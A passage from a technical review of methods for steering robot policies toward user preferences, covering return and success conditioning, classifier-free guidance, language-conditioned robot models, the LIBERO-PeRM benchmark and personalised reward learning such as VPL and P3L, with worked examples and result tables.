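In the gambling game, ESPER earned the full reward of 1, while the plain method earned about zero even with the best choice of target. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games, against 57% for the plain method and 70% for a strong algorithm that estimates future reward. Increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not improve the plain method's results. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its competing networks can be sensitive to their settings.

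Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two clusters can have the same average return but quite different behaviour, and the policy then blends them. This matters more for attributes than for rewards, because a user who asks for a speed of 0.5 wants a steady walk, but a cluster that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 has the same average. Their method conditions the policy on a learned code for the whole future instead of a return. In training, the code may contain information about the agent's later actions, but it may not add information about rewards or states beyond what the past and the current action already predict. At run time, the software samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and uses the best one. In their example, one action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and another always gives 10. A policy asked for a return of 100 chooses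 the first action, which averages 1, whereas their method chooses the second.

#### Setting the bar too high

Many teams avoid numerical targets by labelling their best recordings as successes and imitating those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, because the new policy moves away from the old one only as far as the data justify. If a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating its successes hardly changes it and raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

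The guarantee depends on the definition of success matching what the user wants. Russo simulated 100 actions. One reliably earned about 0.9, and the other 99 averaged 0.5, with outcomes mostly near 0 or 1. He counted an outcome as a success if it exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold helped at first, because the reliable action passed it more often than the others. When the threshold rose too far, the erratic actions passed it more often, and the new policy did worse than the old one. Requests near the top of an attribute's scale carry the same risk.

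The risk is probably small for the simulated walker because, as Paster and colleagues note, standard simulated locomotion tasks involve little or no chance. A real floor has slippery patches, and AlignDiff's selection step would not catch the problem there, since the planner generates future states and can include the lucky grip in its plan. The attribute strength model would score that plan close to 0.9, and the robot would take action A. Replanning after every action limits the harm from any one bad step, but the next plan can rely on luck just as much.

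An agent that can act in the world may recover by repeating the imitation with new recordings. In the example with the 90% and 10% actions, the share of the good action rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then 99%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that this repetition converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. An action the first policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, no matter how many rounds follow.

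### Behaviour that no recording shows

#### Sliding from known preferences to missing ones

When the recordings did not cover a user's preference weights, MODULI's basic planner tended to produce the nearest recorded behaviour. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a second network, the slider, which learns how the planner's output changes as the weights change. If a simulated swimmer makes larger movements as the weight on speed rises, the slider can continue that trend beyond the recorded weights.

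To train the slider, the software shifts the weights of a recorded trajectory up and down by a random amount of at most 0.001. It runs the frozen planner at both settings and divides the difference between the two noise predictions by the distance between the weights. For example, if the planner predicts 0.402 at a speed weight of 0.601 and 0.398 at 0.599, the slider should output 0.004 / 0.002 = 2.

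Suppose a user wants a speed weight of 0.9, and the nearest recorded weight is 0.8. Denoising starts with the planner set to 0.8, and the software moves this setting towards 0.9 over ten steps. At each step it also multiplies a tenth of the gap (0.01) by the slider's output (here 2) and adds the result, 0.02, to the noise prediction. The plan therefore starts from behaviour the training data covers and shifts gradually towards the requested preference.

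To test this, the team made two versions of each dataset, each missing 30% of the trajectories. They sorted the trajectories by the weight on the first objective, then cut out three blocks to make the Shattered version and 15% from each end to make the Narrow version. They compared MODULI with several methods, including MORvS, a plain network that takes the weights and target returns as input and outputs actions. Besides hypervolume, the table shows the return deviation, for which lower is better. This is the average squared distance between the returns reached with the missing weights and the best returns that a network trained on the complete expert data predicts for those weights.

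| Expert recordings | Hypervolume, MORvS | Hypervolume, MODULI | Return deviation, MORvS | Return deviation, MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Shattered | 5.14 | 5.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Walker, Narrow | 4.85 | 5.10 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Hopper, Shattered | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Hopper, Narrow | 1.98 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 2.42 |

MODULI had the lowest return deviation on all 12 Shattered datasets, which have gaps between recorded preferences, but on only eight of the 12 Narrow ones, which lack preferences at the ends of the range. On the Narrow expert hopper dataset, its deviation was almost twice that of MORvS. MODULI is evidently more reliable at filling a gap between recorded preferences than at going past the last one. Its slider does help at the ends, since removing it made results worse on most of the nine Narrow datasets tested, but plots show that it extends the Pareto front only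 slightly.

A slider could probably be adapted to AlignDiff's attribute strengths so that users can request combinations that fall between recorded ones. It would be less useful to someone who wants a walk slower than any in the recordings, because AlignDiff's scale has no setting for that speed.

#### Moving outwards in rounds

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, take a pretrained robot policy and push it towards behaviour that it almost never shows. The user needs no scale, because she only picks the attempts she likes best. Each round has four steps:

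1. The current policy performs the task, for instance 50 times.
2. The user selects the attempts that come closest to what she wants. In most of the experiments, this was the top 40%.
3. The network trains on the selected attempts with a marker in its input, and on all successful attempts so far without the marker.
4. Classifier-free guidance, with the marker as the condition, produces the policy for the next round.

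Suppose a robot lifts a cup to 10 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The best 40% of its attempts average about 11 cm, so a policy that imitated them would also average about 11 cm. Rho and colleagues used a guidance strength of 5 in the form that starts from the unconditioned prediction, which corresponds to w = 4. If the conditioned and unconditioned predictions were bell curves of equal width, guidance would move the average to 10 + 5 × 1 = 15 cm. The original policy would reach that height about once in 3.5 million attempts. The next round would start from cups lifted to around 15 cm.

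The accompanying proof shows that stronger guidance never lowers the user's average satisfaction, provided that the networks are exact and the unmarked branch matches the current policy. But the proof covers only a reweighting of what the policy already does, so an attempt with zero probability stays at zero, as in the result of Brun and Sun. Reaching heights outside the training data depends on how well the networks generalise, which only experiments can show.

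On a real robot arm, the policy had to pick up a cube and put it on a plate. Three rounds of 50 attempts raised the cube's peak height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Three further rounds raised it only to 20.4 cm. When the preference was for speed, 150 attempts cut the average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. When it was for throwing the cube, the throwing distance grew about 4.5 times. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

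The height result is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the starting policy's heights already had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm, or 27% of their mean. A lift of 19.8 cm was about three standard deviations above the average, so it would have been rare but not unheard of. The simulated tests went further, raising the peak height of a bowl by 65% in 320 attempts when the starting policy's variation was only about 7%. In those tests, though, a program ranked the attempts by their geometry, and no person took part.

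When Rho and colleagues repeatedly retrained the policy on the selected attempts without guidance, its behaviour hardly changed on three simulated tasks that required new behaviour. When the goal was to make an unreliable policy succeed more often, this plain imitation did slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks. Guidance is therefore worth its risks mainly when the policy does not yet show the behaviour the user wants.

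#### Fine-tuning to each new preference

Reinforcement learning is the older way to change a pretrained policy. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) ask a person to compare pairs of states from the policy's own attempts, fit a reward to 1,024 of these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the diffusion policy to increase that reward. Because the reward reflects only the new preference, training on it alone can make the policy forget the task. They therefore penalise moving away from the original policy.

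| Preference | Measured effect | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block without entering a forbidden area | Average length rose from 58 to 120 steps | 98% | 90% |
| Stack blocks with their centres aligned | Final offset fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Stack blocks at matching angles | Final misalignment fell from 33 to 21 degrees | 88% | 96% |

According to the text, the share of trajectories that enter the forbidden area rises from 0% to 100%. The plots show the policy learning to stay out, so the percentage almost certainly counts the trajectories that avoid the area. The two stacking preferences also made the task easier, so success rose.

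The penalty needs careful tuning. In the pushing task, a large penalty left the behaviour almost unchanged, and a small one sharply reduced success. The learned reward also stayed near zero in places the original policy had not visited, so it cannot guide further exploration. To avoid this problem in their comparison, Rho and colleagues updated FDPP's reward with fresh labels in every round. They also gave FDPP about twice as many attempts as PrefPI. On one of the three tasks that required new behaviour, FDPP then changed the behaviour more than PrefPI did and succeeded more often. It did worse on the other two and made no meaningful progress on one of them.

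Both methods produce a policy for a single preference, so unlike AlignDiff they need more attempts and training for each new one. PrefPI may be more useful to the team that builds the agent. They could use it to produce slower walks than any of the 32 policies did, add these to the recordings and retrain the planner. They would also have to recompute the strengths. Nobody has tested this combination.

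### What too much guidance does

Guidance amplifies errors as well as preferences. An error of 0.05 in the conditioned prediction becomes 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 in the guided prediction at PrefPI's w = 4, and 0.125 at AlignDiff's w = 1.5. Strong guidance also takes the robot where the networks have seen the fewest examples, and errors are likely to be largest there.

MODULI's text and pseudocode both give a guidance value of 1.5 but use different versions of the guidance formula, so the strength of its planner guidance could be either 0.5 or 1.5 in the notation used here.

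In PrefPI's simulated tests, the early rounds usually kept success above 90% and achieved about half of the total change. Pushing further reduced the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. On a task that rewarded a wide detour before lifting an object, success fell to about 30%.

Rho and colleagues trace that failure to the starting policy, which made almost the same detour every time, averaging 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. When all attempts look alike, the selected ones barely differ from the rest, so guidance amplifies mostly noise. The team checked this with two starting policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. When the demonstrated heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, the guided policy reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. When they ranged from 14 to 16 cm, it reached only about 20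 cm and succeeded about half the time.

For the walker, this is a reason to record varied gaits even if nobody has asked for them yet. It also helps to save the policy after each round of steering and plot success against the amount of change, so the team can go back to the last round in which the robot still completed its task.

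## Giving preferences in words to pretrained robot models

The woman with the walker has to turn "walk quietly, people are asleep" into target strengths and a mask to get the night-time walk she wants. A vision-language-action model can take the sentence itself as input, because it starts from a model that has already learned to connect text with images. Whether the robot then moves quietly depends on whether the training recordings linked such words to different ways of moving.

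### One prompt for the task and the manner

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with the same two parts as the π0 model of Black and colleagues. The pretrained part has about 4 billion parameters and processes the camera images together with the text prompt. The flow-matching part has 860 million and turns the result into movement. Every training recording comes with a prompt, so the model learns which movements go with which words in which scene.

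A preference can be another phrase in the prompt. Li and colleagues write the task after the label "Task:" and the preference after "Preference:", so the policy has no separate input for the preference. For example, the task might be to put a mug on a plate and the preference to pick it up by the handle.

Preferences given in words leave more for the model to interpret than AlignDiff's numeric strengths do. In AlignDiff, a speed of 0.2 has a fixed place between the slowest and fastest recorded clips, and a mask marks attributes that don't matter to the user, such as torso height. "Slow down" has no fixed amount. Its meaning depends on the recordings that came with that phrase, and the user has no setting for asking for half as much. There is also no mask, so the model must learn how to behave when the prompt names no preference. However, the user doesn't need a numeric scale, and the same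 phrase can apply to a mug, a bottle or a drawer.

Some prompts contain both words and numbers. Ai and colleagues add text to each training recording's prompt that gives its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. "Speed: 8000" means that the task took about 8,000 time steps, or 160 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so they can use classifier-free guidance on these labels. Their published weights of 1.3 to 2.2 correspond directly to w, so they are close to AlignDiff's 1.5. At run time, they always ask for top quality, no mistakes and a length near the short end for the task. They use the labels to get good performance from data of mixed quality, rather than to let users choose how the robot behaves.

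*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to AlignDiff. Annotators watch two recordings, name the axes on which they differ, such as speed or carefulness, and say which recording is better on each. For a task of moving toast onto a plate, 295 pairs produced 41 different axis labels. A single reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, scores a recording for a given label. The policy then receives a list of named axes with a target score for each. The annotators name the axes, but the developers still fix the list before they train the policy, and somebody has to pick the target scores.

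### What LIBERO-PeRM tests

In October 2026, Li and colleagues released LIBERO-PeRM, which tests whether models follow a worded preference as well as complete the task. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. It has 312 tasks, each of which combines an instruction, a layout of objects and either one or two preferences or none, and about 40,800 recorded trajectories. The 37 single preferences fall into three kinds:

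- Eight motion preferences constrain the path, such as speeding up, moving higher or keeping away from the stove.
- Fourteen skill preferences change how the robot carries out a step, such as picking up an object by its handle or pushing it instead of lifting it.
- Fifteen user-profile preferences change what the robot chooses, such as red objects or dairy products.

Software produced the recordings from one human demonstration per skill, using a motion planner to turn the demonstration's key points into many variants. People checked samples of the result, and 15 survey participants rated the demonstrations 9.1 out of 10 for human likeness and the preferences 8.4 for plausibility.

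Li and colleagues score satisfaction separately from task success by giving each episode a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, with 0 for any failed task. The satisfaction score is the average label over all episodes. If one of four episodes fails and the other three succeed with labels of 1, 3/4 and 1/4, success is 75% and satisfaction is 50%. A satisfaction score of 25% doesn't mean that the robot met the preference in a quarter of its attempts.

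### Models without preference training

Li and colleagues first gave the preferences to six existing models that had never trained on them. The best, π0.5, an earlier successor to π0, completed 97.6% of tasks when given no preference. With a skill preference in the prompt, it completed every task but scored only 25% for satisfaction. With a motion preference, it completed 97.5% and scored 24.4%. Both satisfaction scores are a quarter of the success rate, as they would be if every completed episode had received the label 1/4. The robot did the tasks in its usual way, with almost no change to match the preference.

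User-profile preferences were harder in a different way, because they change which object the robot has to fetch. π0.5 completed 19% of these tasks and also scored 19% for satisfaction. The other models mostly did worse. UniVLA, for example, completed 72% of the tasks with a skill preference but scored 4% for satisfaction.

Li and colleagues report an overall satisfaction of 37.9% for π0.5, which can't be the average of its scores for the three kinds of preference because it is higher than all of them. The scores for each kind are safer to rely on.

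### What fine-tuning changes

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on their recordings with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared three training methods. Preference-only training uses only the new benchmark's recordings, mixed training combines them with ordinary LIBERO recordings, and sequential training uses the ordinary recordings first and the new ones afterwards.

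The first column of results gives task success and the others give preference satisfaction, all as percentages. In the last column, the prompt only hints at the preference. For example, it mentions that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, rather than asking the robot to use the handle.

| Training | Success without a preference | All preferences | Motion | Skill | User profile | Hinted preferences |
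|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-only | not tested | 82.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 42.6 |
| Mixed | 91.0 | 84.5 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 70.1 |
| Sequential | 52.3 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 68.3 |
| Preference-only, new layouts | not tested | 28.4 | 43.4 | 26.9 | 20.6 | not tested |

So a few thousand recordings are enough to teach these preferences on layouts that the model has seen. Sequential training is the worst choice because the second stage damages ordinary behaviour, and almost half of the tasks without a preference then fail. Mixed training keeps most of the ordinary behaviour and handles hints much better, but task success for motion preferences fell from 90% to 67%. This may be because the ordinary recordings show the same kinds of movement at a normal pace and along a normal path, which pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

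On new layouts, satisfaction dropped from 82% to 28%. Most of this drop came from failed tasks, since success fell from 85% to 37%. Among the tasks the robot completed, average satisfaction was about 76%, compared with 97% on known layouts. The model had learned much of what the phrases mean but could not complete tasks reliably in unfamiliar scenes.

### Why varied layouts and plain examples help

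Li and colleagues found that 2,250 demonstrations worked better when spread over five layouts than when concentrated on two. Adding matched examples without a preference also helped, even with the number of layouts held at three.

A shortcut in training explains both results. If every recording with a stove shows the arm making a detour, and every prompt for those recordings asks the robot to keep away from the stove, the model can learn to make a detour whenever it sees that scene, without using the words. When the same phrase appears with five layouts, the model can't tie the detour to a single scene. A matched example shows the same scene with a direct path and no preference in the prompt, so the model has to use the words to choose the right path.

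*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how strong this shortcut is by removing the instruction. π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the LIBERO tasks on average, against 96.9% with the instruction. In one of the four groups of tasks, all the goals share a single scene. Success without the instruction was only 10% in that group, so the model does use the instruction when the image doesn't show which task to do.

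They then asked for different but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. π0.5 did the new task 13% of the time and the old one 61% of the time. Their remedy, which resembles classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between the full model's actions and those of a network that is given only the images. This raised success on the new tasks to 22%. *CAST* (2025) addresses the same shortcut by adding labels to the training data for other things the robot could have done in a scene. In manipulation tasks with distracting objects, the model trained this way succeeded twice as often as the standard one.

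#### Losing the preference again

Further training can also undo what a model has learned about preferences. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eight tasks with phrases such as "grasp low" in the prompt, then moved it to a new task. Before any further training, it followed the preference in 80% of attempts for where to place an object and 88% for how high to grasp it, but it often failed the task. Fine-tuning it on 100 demonstrations of the new task, with no preference in the prompts, raised success on the grasping task from 85% to 95%. But preference following fell to 52% for placement and 50% for grasp height, which is no better than chance because each preference had two options.

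Examples without a preference seem to have helped in Li and colleagues' experiment but not in Hong and colleagues' because the training mixtures differed. Li and colleagues trained on examples with and without a preference together, so the phrase still helped the model predict the right action. In the second stage of Hong and colleagues' experiment, low and high grasps appeared equally often and the prompt never distinguished them, so the model stopped responding to the phrase. Sequential training in LIBERO-PeRM had the opposite problem, and the model lost ordinary behaviour after a final stage on preferences. Both sequentially trained models kept the behaviour they had practised in the last stage.

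Hong and colleagues have the model label the new demonstrations itself. During the first stage, it also learns to answer questions such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high. A frozen copy then labels the new recordings, with 96% accuracy across five kinds of preference, and the policy trains on prompts that include these labels. Preference following stayed at 83% and 90%. On a real arm, the method followed 37 of 40 requests, compared with 21 when trained without the labels. The method can't create a style that the demonstrations lack.

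### Combining and separating preferences

A user may have two preferences at once, like the woman who wants to walk slowly with short strides. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on two preferences separately and then asked for both together. It succeeded in 25% of attempts, compared with 58% on the prompts it was trained on. Every successful attempt satisfied both preferences in full, so the difficulty was in carrying out the combination at all.

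In the reverse test, the model trained on one preference alone and on that preference paired with a second, then had to follow only the second. It did worse, completing 37.5% of the tasks and scoring 0% for satisfaction. Because it had never seen the second preference by itself, it apparently never learned which part of the movement belonged to which phrase.

Training on every combination avoids the problem. Hong and colleagues included all four pairings of two release heights and two placements in the demonstrations, and their policy followed both preferences in 94% of attempts. But ten preferences with two options each would give 1,024 combinations.

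Giving the policy a separate score for each preference may be an easier solution. In one of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks, the recordings showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg quickly and on the right peg slowly. The policy received one score for speed and another for the choice of peg, and it learned to put the nut on the right peg faster than in any recording. But it also learned from its own later attempts, so the result is only loosely comparable with LIBERO-PeRM.

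Random masking like AlignDiff's, which trains the planner to follow any one attribute alone, might help fix the failure to separate preferences. When a recording shows two worded preferences, a team could sometimes delete one of the phrases from its prompt. But the model might then add the unnamed preference when a user asks for only the other, which is harmless if the user doesn't care and annoying if she does.

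### When the words conflict

Two requests can also contradict each other. A robot can't speed up and slow down at the same time, or put a bowl on the stove while keeping away from it. Li and colleagues tested both types of conflict.

When two preferences conflicted, the evaluation counted whichever one the robot satisfied better. Success fell from 73% on the trained prompts to 66% on the conflicting ones, and satisfaction from 63% to 48%. The model did not strongly favour either preference, as the rates at which it followed them differed by only 11 percentage points. The scoring rule is generous because a robot that picks between the two at random gets full credit, although the person who asked would surely have wanted one outcome more than the other.

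When the preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33% of attempts, the preference in 29%, and neither in 38%. These percentages match 8, 7 and 9 attempts out of 24, so the first two may differ by a single attempt. The conflict can't explain all the failures, because the same policy succeeded only half the time on the prompts it had trained on. Still, a robot that stalls or drops the object in a third of such cases is worse than one that follows either instruction.

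The scoring gives priority to the task, but nothing in the model enforces this. A fixed ranking of requirements, like the one Jia and How apply during sampling, would enforce it from outside the model, provided that somebody can write a cost function for each requirement. Asking the user would often be better. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), which is designed to measure a step towards that, gives robots instructions that can't be carried out as stated, both in the usual format and with explicit guidance to check first. It keeps the original feasible task as a control, because a robot that refuses everything would also avoid every impossible task.

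### What the benchmark leaves out

Li and colleagues list several limits. They study only preferences that are fixed in advance, can be put into words and can be measured automatically, which excludes preferences that change over time or that a robot would have to infer from past behaviour. The software that made the recordings may have introduced its own patterns into them. The tests combine at most two preferences and never check whether a robot notices a conflict or asks about it. They did not use a real robot or run a long-term study with users, and their survey of 15 people was only a first check.

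The reported spread for the fine-tuned models also comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the model were trained again. Each phrase has one automatic measure, so "speed up" is satisfied when the arm is fast enough for the benchmark, whether or not a particular person would agree.

Adding a preference to the list takes about 20 minutes of human work if the preference applies to about five tasks. This includes one demonstration and a description of how to measure the preference. Adding one takes longer if it needs a new skill or if software can't observe it.

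### Letting a language model choose the amount

Words work well for telling a robot whether to grasp a mug by the handle or the rim, but poorly for telling it how hard to press on a table. One alternative is to adjust the model without words. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) changes how high a pretrained robot model carries objects by training an update of only 64 parameters on a reward for height. The update worked on a task it had not been trained on, but the user cannot control it at run time.

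*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) still takes preferences in words, but does not pass them to the robot policy. A language model converts what the user says into a single number that encodes the style of motion, and the policy takes this number as input.

#### Learning a code that a language model can use

During training, an encoder network reads a whole demonstration and compresses it into the code. The policy receives the code and the current state and has to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A firm wipe and a gentle wipe call for different actions in the same state, so the policy can only get both right if the code carries the style. A second penalty arranges the codes:

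penalty = (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β dᵢⱼ)².

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the codes of two demonstrations, dᵢⱼ is the average distance between their states at matching moments, and β is a learned constant. Demonstrations that differ twice as much should therefore have codes twice as far apart.

In the wiping task, the height of the arm set the pressure, from 5 cm for the firmest wipe to 15 cm for the gentlest. If the codes for these extremes are 0 and 1, the penalty pushes the code for a 10 cm wipe towards 0.5. Without the penalty, the policy could imitate the demonstrations just as well with the 10 cm wipe coded as 0.9, and a request for medium pressure would then produce the wrong height.

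At run time, the language model receives the range of codes, the current code and a description of the style at each end. Its instructions are to move the code by 10–20% of the range for a word like "slightly" and by 30–40% for "much". From a code of 0.5, "slightly firmer" would give 0.3 to 0.4, or a height of about 8 to 9 cm. AlignDiff's sentence matching instead always moves a setting halfway to its limit. With the language model, only the two extreme styles need labels, so the demonstrations in between can stay unlabelled.

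#### Wiping and folding

Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on a simulated arm that wiped a table, with 30 demonstrations at five heights, and on a real arm that folded a T-shirt with a person, with 15 demonstrations at three degrees of tightness. The seven target styles for wiping and five for folding included some that no demonstration had shown. They measured error as the distance between the arm's position and the position the target style called for.

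TacStyle had the lowest error on both tasks. A policy that took the phrases directly came close only when every style in the data was labelled. When only the two extremes were labelled, as they were for TacStyle, it did worst. The penalty that spaces out the codes made little difference for wiping but a large one for folding, where the link between joint positions and style is more complicated.

The clearest gap between TacStyle and the policy that took phrases directly was on relative requests. The team asked five times for a slightly looser fold, starting from the tightest, and three times for a slightly tighter one, starting from the loosest. TacStyle changed the tightness in the right direction each time. The other policy soon settled on much the same tightness for both requests, even when the prompt described the previous fold. Its language encoder gave "more tightly" and "more loosely"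 similar representations, so the policy barely distinguished between them.

These experiments are small, and a language model that knew the task wrote all the users' requests. Real people's requests are vaguer and less consistent. The code also covers one style at a time, as Robledo and colleagues point out, so it can't handle a request to wipe firmly but slowly.

That limit would matter for the walker, because its 32 recorded policies differ in speed, height and stride all at once, and a single code would blend them. AlignDiff's attribute strengths separate these properties. A language model could set them in the same way, given a description of both ends of each scale, and leave the mask at zero for any attribute the user didn't mention. Equal steps on those scales would also reflect differences people can see, whereas TacStyle's codes follow distances between the robot's states.

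## Finding out what a particular user wants

AlignDiff's planner takes a list of strengths and a mask, and a vision-language-action model takes a sentence, so somebody has to find the right input for each user. The user can adjust the controls herself, compare clips, describe what she wants, or correct the robot while it works. These methods differ in how much work she has to do and how much the software has to infer.

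The software has the least to infer when users set the attributes themselves. To get her night-time walk, the woman lowers the speed and stride length, watches a few seconds of walking and adjusts again. Guan and colleagues tested a similar loop of about ten requests. Setting the attributes herself works as long as she knows which one to change. If the walk strikes her as menacing, she may not know whether to lower the torso, shorten the stride or slow the walk down, and five attributes with three levels each already allow 243 settings. It is then easier for her to choose between clips and let the software work out the setting.

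### Inferring a code from a user's answers

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which trains an encoder to take a set of comparisons that one person has answered and return a normal distribution over learned codes for that person's preferences. A reward network takes a state and a code drawn from that distribution and returns a score. A policy takes the same code as its preference signal.

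The encoder and the reward network train together on answers from many users. For each answer, the penalty is

penalty = −log P(answer | clips, z) + KL(this user's curve ‖ standard bell curve).

Here z is the code, and P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For a code of one number with mean m and standard deviation s, its KL divergence from the standard normal distribution is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of 0.82. If the encoder ignores the answers and always returns the standard normal distribution, the divergence is zero.

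This second term keeps all users' codes in the same region, so the team can later draw random codes from it to train the policy. But it can also push the encoder to ignore users' answers, a failure called posterior collapse that turns VPL back into an averaged reward. For example, if half the users prefer one clip and half prefer the other, the penalty for each answer is 0.69 without a code. A code that perfectly revealed a user's preference would remove at most 0.69 but add 0.82 through the KL term, raising the total loss. A code can still lower the total loss if it helps to predict several answers, or if the team gives the KL term less weight.

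Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards. One code may produce rewards between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 100, which makes it hard to train one policy on both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a state's score with the average probability that this user would prefer it to other states in the data. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three other states, the new score is 0.7. This is a Borda count, like the one implicit in a pooled reward, but it uses only one user's predicted choices.

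To train the policy, the software draws codes at random, labels the recordings with the reward that each code implies, and runs offline reinforcement learning. A new user then answers a few questions, and the encoder infers her code from the answers. The policy needs no further training. The users in the experiments were all programs. In a simulated maze where they had different goals for the agent, this policy did nearly as well as an agent that knew the goal, while a policy trained on the pooled reward went to a wrong goal.

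#### Where VPL broke down

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) had much less success with VPL on longer tasks. The encoder began to return invalid numbers when they trained it on sets of 5 or 25 answers for a simulated humanoid, or 30 for a simulated kitchen, so they reduced the sets to one answer for the humanoid and 20 for the kitchen. A single answer can't reveal much about a user, so it is no surprise that VPL then predicted 75% of the humanoid users' choices, against 76% for a pooled reward.

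Kalra and colleagues also object that VPL needs to know which answers came from the same person, and that its encoder accepts only a fixed number of answers, so they had to train a new model for each number they tested. The first limitation is inherent to the method, but the second seems specific to the version for control tasks, because Poddar and colleagues' version for language models combines the answers with an attention layer, and in one test they gave it between one and four. VPL also did worse than PREC's group policies when each user had labelled only 50 to 100 clips.

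### Weighting shared directions

The method that Kalra and colleagues propose instead is called P3L, for Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning. It assumes that people's tastes differ along a few shared directions, so the software only has to learn how much weight each direction has for a new user. It works in five steps:

1. **Embed the trajectories.** A network learns to fill in hidden parts of recorded trajectories. A layer on top of it then learns to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Two copies of a trajectory with different parts hidden should get similar embeddings, and two different trajectories should get different ones.
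2. **Subtract.** For every comparison in the crowd's data, the software subtracts the embedding of the rejected trajectory from that of the chosen one.
3. **Find the main directions.** Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, reduces these differences to a handful of directions.
4. **Weight the directions.** A new user answers some comparisons, and directions that predict her answers well get more weight.
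5. **Train a policy.** The weighted directions define a reward for trajectories, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase it.

No step requires the annotators' identities, but if the team has them, it can train the summary layer to place trajectories close together when the same person preferred them.

PCA usually subtracts the mean of the data first, so the directions it finds would mostly leave out preferences that all users share, such as the walker not falling. A team would have to add these to the reward separately.

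#### The weights, worked through

For each answer, a direction has a margin, which is how much further the chosen trajectory lies along that direction than the rejected one. A positive margin means that the direction predicted the answer correctly. The weight of direction i is

kᵢ = exp(average of log σ(marginᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(average of log σ(marginⱼ)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a margin into a probability and the averages run over the user's answers.

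Suppose direction 1 gives margins of 2 and 1 on a user's two answers, and direction 2 gives −1 and 1. Direction 1 then assigns probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73 to her choices, and direction 2 assigns 0.27 and 0.73. The exponential of the average log probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.80 for direction 1 and 0.44 for direction 2. Dividing each mean by their sum gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

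The formula, as printed, averages over the answers, so the weights would still be 0.64 and 0.36 if she gave the same pattern of answers a hundred times. More answers make the weights less dependent on chance but don't push them closer to 0 or 1. Bayes' rule would add up the logarithms instead, giving direction 1 a weight of 0.77 after these two answers and more than 0.99 after eight answers with the same pattern. That would suit a user whose taste follows exactly one direction, but not one whose taste is a mixture, because the software would end up ignoring all but one part of it.

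The full method also includes the reverse of each direction, because PCA can't determine which end people like. Direction 2 was right once and wrong once by the same margin, so its reversed copy gets the same weight and the two cancel out. This cancelling removes much of the influence of directions that don't matter to the user.

#### Good predictions, poor policies

In the reaching task, a simulated arm has four possible goals, and each of four scripted users wants a different one. The kitchen tests use a robot arm and two, three or four scripted users, who each want one job done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The table gives the percentage of a user's unseen choices that each method predicted. For the kitchen, it also gives the percentage of attempts in which the resulting policy did the job.

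| Test | Pooled reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, choices predicted | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Two-task kitchen, choices predicted | 50.0 | 50.4 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Two-task kitchen, job done | 27.4 | 36.3 | 83.4 | 33.4 |
| Three-task kitchen, choices predicted | 53.2 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
| Three-task kitchen, job done | 18.1 | 13.4 | 79.9 | 24.3 |
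| Four-task kitchen, choices predicted | 55.3 | 51.7 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| Four-task kitchen, job done | 0.0 | 10.3 | 66.1 | 4.6 |

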